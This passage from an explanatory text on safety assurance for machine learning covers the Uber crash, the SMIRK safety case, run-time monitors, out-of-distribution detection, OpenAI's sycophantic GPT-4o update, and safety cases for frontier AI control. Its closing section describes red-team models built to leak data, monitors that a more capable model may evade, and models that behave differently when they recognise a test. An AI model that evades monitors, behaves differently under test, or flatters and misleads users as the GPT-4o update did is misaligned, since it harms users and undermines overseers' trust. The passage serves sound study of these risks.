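The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so Michigan's results no longer apply elsewhere and each hospital has to repeat the validation. Wong and colleagues needed only stored scores and patient records for their validation, so any hospital that kept both could have done the same years earlier.

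### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found a serious fault within days because it appeared in conversations that millions of people could read. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

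The update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and newer training data. Each had looked like an improvement. One change added a training reward for the kind of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Confirming this would require training a set of models, each with one change left out.

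The new version then passed most of its checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | They liked it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None existed for releases |

OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

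The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the new version. Users give a thumbs-up to whatever pleases them as they read, whether it is a good answer or flattery. The training signal and the test therefore shared a hidden correlation, as in the X-ray studies. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and theirs was the only check that did not depend on ordinary users' approval.

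The warning that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight, but expert testers presumably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and a company that stopped for each of them would release very little. A better response is to turn the doubt into a measurement. OpenAI could have given both versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them, which would have taken less time than the rollback.

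OpenAI could go back to a version that already had a record from weeks of public use. Waymo could not fix its handling of school buses this way, because its older software had the same fault.

### Causes without rates

Each of these investigations established something that statistics alone could not. The Tempe timeline is only one case, but it is enough to show that a system can lose the evidence that a person is crossing the road when it changes how it classifies them. Repeating an event with one factor changed makes the explanation stronger, as Volvo did when it simulated the crash with emergency braking switched back on.

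An investigation starts from a failure, so it doesn't show how often the same fault occurs. The NTSB did not examine the evenings on which Uber's software changed its classification of a pedestrian and nothing happened, and there may have been ten of these or ten thousand. Cameras on the buses revealed Austin's violations, so a district without cameras might have just as many and report none. A count of known cases therefore depends both on how often a fault occurs and on how hard people look for it.

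The list of causes also depends on who writes it. The NTSB put the test driver's phone use first, followed by Uber's safety culture. An engineer using the same report to improve the software would start with the positions the software discarded. Both are right, because several faults together caused the crash, and removing any one of a few of them would probably have prevented it. So nobody can say what share of the crash was due to machine learning.

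Once an investigation has identified a cause that no one had thought to look for, developers can often work out how frequently it occurs, if they have kept their logs. Uber could have searched its recordings for every object that its software reclassified more than twice in three seconds, and counted how many were pedestrians. Waymo can count each stop for a school bus and check how it ended. The logs of uneventful driving supply the denominator for the rate.

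## Safety cases and run-time monitors: combining the evidence

An assessor may have the pedestrian detector's data audit, its measured error rate, the results of some swap tests and a year of logs. Each covers only part of the question, so a safety case explains in writing why they are enough together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

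### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They build each one from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians in its ODD". Evidence is a fact relevant to the claim, such as the detector having missed 1% of 18,400 pedestrians in a held-out test. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here it could be Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true rate within one percentage point of the measured one with 95% confidence, if the pictures are independent and fairly sampled from the ODD.

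A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as road logs in which the detector missed 5% of pedestrians. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. For example, if all 18,400 test pictures come from the streets where the developers collected the training data, the detector may still be as good as claimed, but the test no longer shows it. Hidden correlations, such as the snow behind the bears, are usually undercutting defeaters in a safety case.

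The writers of the case record each defeater and answer it with further claims and evidence, such as a test in another city, so the case grows as people challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts challenged the templates.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a process for collecting the evidence while engineers build the learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through it for a camera system that detects stop signs:

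| Stage | What the engineers produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, given the system and environment around it | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames; report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames; place signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that suit a model, with reviews or simulations to justify the translation | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
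| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, and checks against the requirements | Remove German signs that British roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions and the results of the developers' own tests | Choose the candidate model with the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never used, and proofs where possible | Find how much fog it takes to push the precision below 0.90 |
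| 6. Deployment | Tests on the real hardware and a plan for monitoring | Repeat the tests after rounding the weights for the car's computer |

The first row shows why AMLAS starts with the whole system. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, an error rate of 1% per frame means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. That is tolerable only if the component that decides when to brake waits for the same result from several frames.

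The translation in Stage 2 is the weakest step in the example. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. Many different mixtures of missed signs and false detections can produce a score of 0.90, so the engineers still have to show that this score implies all three requirements from Stage 1. Paterson and colleagues require engineers to justify this step, but they also list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question.

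The data requirement for completeness covers every viable combination of the six conditions in Stage 2. Their ranges give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. For Stage 5, the independent testers deliberately collect a larger share of difficult cases than occurs on the road, such as half-hidden signs in fog at dusk. The error rate on this data helps find weaknesses but doesn't predict the error rate on the road.

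Stage 6 continues for as long as the system is in use. When hospitals began using an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its developers discovered that it could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the tissue. The original hazard analysis, which feeds Stage 1, had not included this hazard, so they had to go back to it.

### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

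Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, but the Swedish collaboration that had asked engineers about learned components in 2017 later published one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The team released the code, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes, and warned that nobody should ever install SMIRK in a real vehicle.

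SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain (ODD) as small as they could: a single-lane country road, clear weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLO network. If the network detects a pedestrian and neither of two further checks blocks the braking, the car brakes as hard as it can.

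One requirement runs through the documents like this:

1. *Hazard.* The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, who may die.
2. *System requirement.* The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. *Component requirement.* The learned component identifies the pedestrian in every valid scenario once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds.
4. *Target.* It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
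5. *Data requirement.* The images include every type of pedestrian found in the ODD.
6. *Data.* The team filmed eight figures from the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios each.
7. *Training.* A log records which figures the developers used, the type of network, ten passes through the data, and a threshold of 0.448 for reporting a pedestrian.
8. *Test.* A separate team measures the miss rate within 50 metres on figures that the developers did not use.

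The trace stops at the trained network, between the training log and the test, because no document links any of the network's roughly 7.5 million weights to the 7% target. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs. The test can show how often the network finds the pedestrian, but not which features it uses.

Apart from that gap, the documents let a reviewer see what has been left out and object to it, as requirements documents should. The eight figures, for example, are men and women in three styles of clothing, a boy and a male road worker. None uses a wheelchair, and the requirements limit SMIRK to people who are upright. Formal inspections of the requirements found two omissions, which led the team to add that pedestrians' size and appearance must not matter.

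Outsiders can also check the tests. For trials of the whole system, Borg and colleagues defined six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions, along with starting positions, distances and speeds. Their 25 scenarios do not cover every pair of values, although they describe them that way. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them. The published list contains 21 of these pairs, and none of its scenarios has the child walking straight towards the car. The team may have excluded some pairs on purpose, but it is hard to see why a child could not walk that way.

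### What SMIRK's tests can show

The developers trained the network on three figures and used two others for their own tests. The independent team received the last three: a businesswoman, the boy and the road worker. This is a harder test than holding out random images, because the network has to recognise figures that were not in its training data. However, the test still uses the same simulator, road and sunshine.

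The team planned to report results for the whole set and for eight slices of it: near, far, running, walking, partly hidden, male, female and child. But the set has only three human figures, so the female slice contains just one woman, in business clothes. If the network did worse on her than on the road worker, nobody could tell whether the cause was her sex or her clothes.

Borg and colleagues name the lack of realistic negative examples as a particular limit of simulated data. Only about 320 of the roughly 139,000 development images (0.23%) showed an object other than a pedestrian, and it was always a cylinder. Training would rarely have penalised a network for reporting anything upright beside the road as a pedestrian, so it would have done little to teach the network what a person looks like. The tests add spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, but no deer or road signs.

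They also found that people easily misread object detection results. The team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least half the area they cover together. In one image, a pedestrian's arm made the true box much larger than the network's, and a sensible detection counted as a false alarm. An image counts as a miss only if the network draws no box at all, so a box in the wrong place doesn't affect the 7% target. It counts against a separate limit of one false alarm per thousand images. A reviewer therefore has to read the two figures together.

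Another requirement concerns runs of five frames. In 99% of these runs, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. If it missed each frame independently with probability $q$, the share of acceptable runs would be

$$(1-q)^5+5q(1-q)^4.$$

For $q=0.07$, this is only 96%. To reach 99%, the network could miss at most about 3.3% of frames. If misses cluster, as they tend to in video, the limit is lower still. The requirement for runs is much closer to what the brake needs than an average over single frames, and it is also stricter.

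Borg and colleagues conclude that they have sufficient evidence for the use of machine learning in SMIRK, which is a defensible claim within the simulator. They also report that even this tiny ODD produced a large safety case, which gives some idea of the work a city street would require.

### Monitor/actuator pairs

Engineers may never be able to trace a network's behaviour completely, so they also look for ways to reduce the harm its mistakes can do. In their 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner proposed the monitor/actuator pair. The actuator does the work and may be a learned component. The monitor checks whether the result is acceptable and shuts the actuator down if it isn't. The monitor has to meet the highest integrity level, but it can be much simpler than the actuator, so its developers can specify, trace and test it as usual. The actuator can then have a lower integrity level, because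 its mistakes do harm only if the monitor misses them.

Take a learned planner that chooses a car's path and speed in town. A monitor can calculate the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$, with a reaction delay $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance $d$ is 23 metres. If a sensor reports anything in the car's path closer than that, the monitor brakes, regardless of the planner's output. This rule doesn't depend on how the planner works, and a tester can check it at 22, 23 and 24 metres. Shutting down is not always safe, though. On an expressway, a second planner and monitor have to take over and bring the car to a controlled stop.

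A run-time monitor works well for a planner because it can check the plan against the positions of obstacles. But if the monitor gets those positions from the same learned detector as the planner, and the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. A monitor that checks the detector itself seems to need its own perception, which may have to be another learned component with the same problems.

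One partial answer is to use a different kind of sensor, such as radar, which can often detect an obstacle without recognising what it is. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests searching radar data for places where the camera may have missed someone.

SMIRK brakes only if its radar and camera agree, so the radar cannot correct the camera's misses. If the radar detects 98% of pedestrians, the camera detects 93%, and they fail independently, a car that requires both detections will brake for 91% of pedestrians. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will brake for 99.9% of them, but also for every traffic cone in its path. SMIRK's designers required agreement because they judged that a driver can easily brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes for no reason. The first part of that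 reasoning does not apply to a driverless car, which has nobody to brake for the pedestrians the system misses.

Run-time checks can also use physical limits. SMIRK's programmed rules include one that pedestrians do not fly. Burton mentions checking whether a pedestrian has changed faster than a real one could. Such a check might have flagged the flickering classifications before the Tempe crash, but it can't reveal a person whom no sensor detected.

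Restricting the conditions is the most dependable answer. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance in the formula falls from 23 metres to 10, so the monitor has to find obstacles in a shorter stretch of road. Engineers can enforce a speed limit or a ban on driving at night without a learned component. A ban on driving in fog is harder to enforce because the car first has to detect the fog.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

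A monitor can also check whether an input differs too much from the training data for the network to judge it reliably. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, which compresses each image into 1,024 numbers, reconstructs the image from them, and measures the error. The autoencoder was trained only on images from the training data, so the error should be larger for unfamiliar images. If the error exceeds a fixed limit, SMIRK rejects the image and doesn't brake.

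Borg and colleagues found the autoencoder's results for close objects highly unreliable, so they switched the check off below 10 metres. Beyond that distance, an object that SMIRK has rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images show. This prevents the car from braking for a cone that the autoencoder rejects in one image and accepts in a later one. But if the autoencoder raises a false alarm and rejects a real pedestrian before braking starts, the car will not brake for her until the check switches off at 10 metres, and perhaps not even then. At 70 km/h, the car covers that distance in about half a second.

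The two kinds of mistake trade off because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a detector gives each scene a score, and that the scores of familiar scenes follow a bell curve around 0, those of very unfamiliar scenes one around 3, and those of slightly unfamiliar scenes one around 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of raising the limit for an alarm:

| Limit | False alarms in 100,000 familiar scenes | Missed, of 100 very unfamiliar scenes | Missed, of 100 slightly unfamiliar scenes |
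|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,681 | 7 | 69 |
| 2.33 | 1,000 | 25 | 91 |
| 3.09 | 100 | 54 | 98 |

No limit is good in every column. Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so most alarms are false even in the bottom row, and the car's operator will be tempted to raise the limit further.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli reviewed dozens of such methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (October 2025). They confirm that inputs close to the training data remain much harder to recognise as unfamiliar than distant ones. They explain that a detector sensitive enough to notice a slightly different kind of object also tends to react to noise or a small change in the light. One comparison they cite found that no method was best for all data sets and models. The best overall was one of the simplest, which treats an input as unfamiliar when the network gives no class a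 high probability. Another comparison tested 20 methods with errors in the training labels. All of them performed worse to some degree, and many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

Hodge and colleagues object to researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A car may cope well with a kind of lorry it has never seen. It may also fail on an ordinary scene, because training can leave gaps even where there was plenty of data, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to catch such failures. A good detection score therefore doesn't tell an assessor how many accidents the monitor would prevent. Hodge and colleagues found only limited work that tests these detectors in safety-critical uses, and the results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers chose. An assessor should ask for a test of the whole system,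 including what the car does after an alarm.

### From evidence to confidence

Burton describes a failure as a chain, which gives a way to connect a monitor's performance with the rest of the evidence. A *cause*, such as missing training data, leaves an *insufficiency* in the model. An input that triggers the insufficiency produces an *error* in the output, which becomes a *failure* of the system only if nothing downstream corrects it. Engineers can break the chain at any point, and Burton sorts evidence by where in the chain it applies: measured failure rates, tests of particular weaknesses in the model, measures taken during operation, and improvements to the design.

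His definition of acceptable safety is

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\text{ and }G(i)}P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)}P(i)}\ge AC.$$

Here $P(i)$ is how often input $i$ occurs in use, $A(i)$ means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the ODD, $G(i)$ means that the system's output satisfies its safety guarantee, and $AC$ is the lowest acceptable share of good outcomes. Nobody knows $P(i)$ for a city street, so engineers set a measurable target for each weakness and another for the share of the resulting errors that the run-time measures catch. They infer from these targets that the inequality holds. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants to make it as small as possible.

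Each type of error needs its own target. Suppose the detector misses 1,000 pedestrians in testing. Radar finds 882 of the 900 who stand beside lamp posts and 20 of the 100 who stand close to a metal barrier. Overall, radar catches about 90% of the misses, but on a road lined with barriers it would catch only about 20%. Burton's table of errors for a pedestrian detector has no run-time remedy for wrong classifications, so those have to be addressed entirely through training and design.

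The other approaches treat confidence more loosely. An AMLAS case has a place for a justification beside each important step, and a reviewer decides whether it is convincing. This makes it hard to leave a step out, but it doesn't ensure that the justification is strong. Bloomfield and colleagues address this by collecting the doubts about a claim and combining them into an adjusted confidence. They admit that the "calculus of confidence" for combining doubts is still a research topic, and that in many cases experts will simply judge that the remaining doubts are small.

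It would be useful to express confidence in a safety case as a number, because the conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues needs a prior confidence and a good safety case is the obvious source. But nobody has an agreed procedure for deciding whether a set of audits, tests and answered defeaters justifies 90% confidence or only 60%. With Burton's approach, the assessor can at least see which links need measuring. Looking for defeaters is a better way to find links that nobody has drawn, and the two methods are easy to combine.

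### Safety cases for frontier training

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities support the first argument, but that argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough.

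The argument from controls closely resembles the argument for a monitor/actuator pair. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent inside a company that might try to leak sensitive data. A red team, playing the attacker, builds models that deliberately try to leak the data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The case then depends on claims that a reviewer can challenge, such as that the red team got its models to perform as well as they can and that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test. The objection to monitors of perception also applies here, because a simpler monitor may not recognise what a more capable model is doing.

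The developer has to write a safety case for *training* such a model before the run begins, when the weights do not yet exist, so there is nothing to put into Stages 4 and 5 of AMLAS. Results from smaller models or from earlier points in the run can help, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that behaviour can change within a short stretch of training. Until someone can show how far such results apply to the model being trained, the case has to rely mainly on containment: which computers, tools and networks the model can reach while it trains, and who can stop the run. Engineers can specify and test most of that with ordinary methods. They still lack both dependable evidence that a model behaves the same when it recognises a test as when it does not, and an agreed rule for how often to repeat the tests as the weights change.
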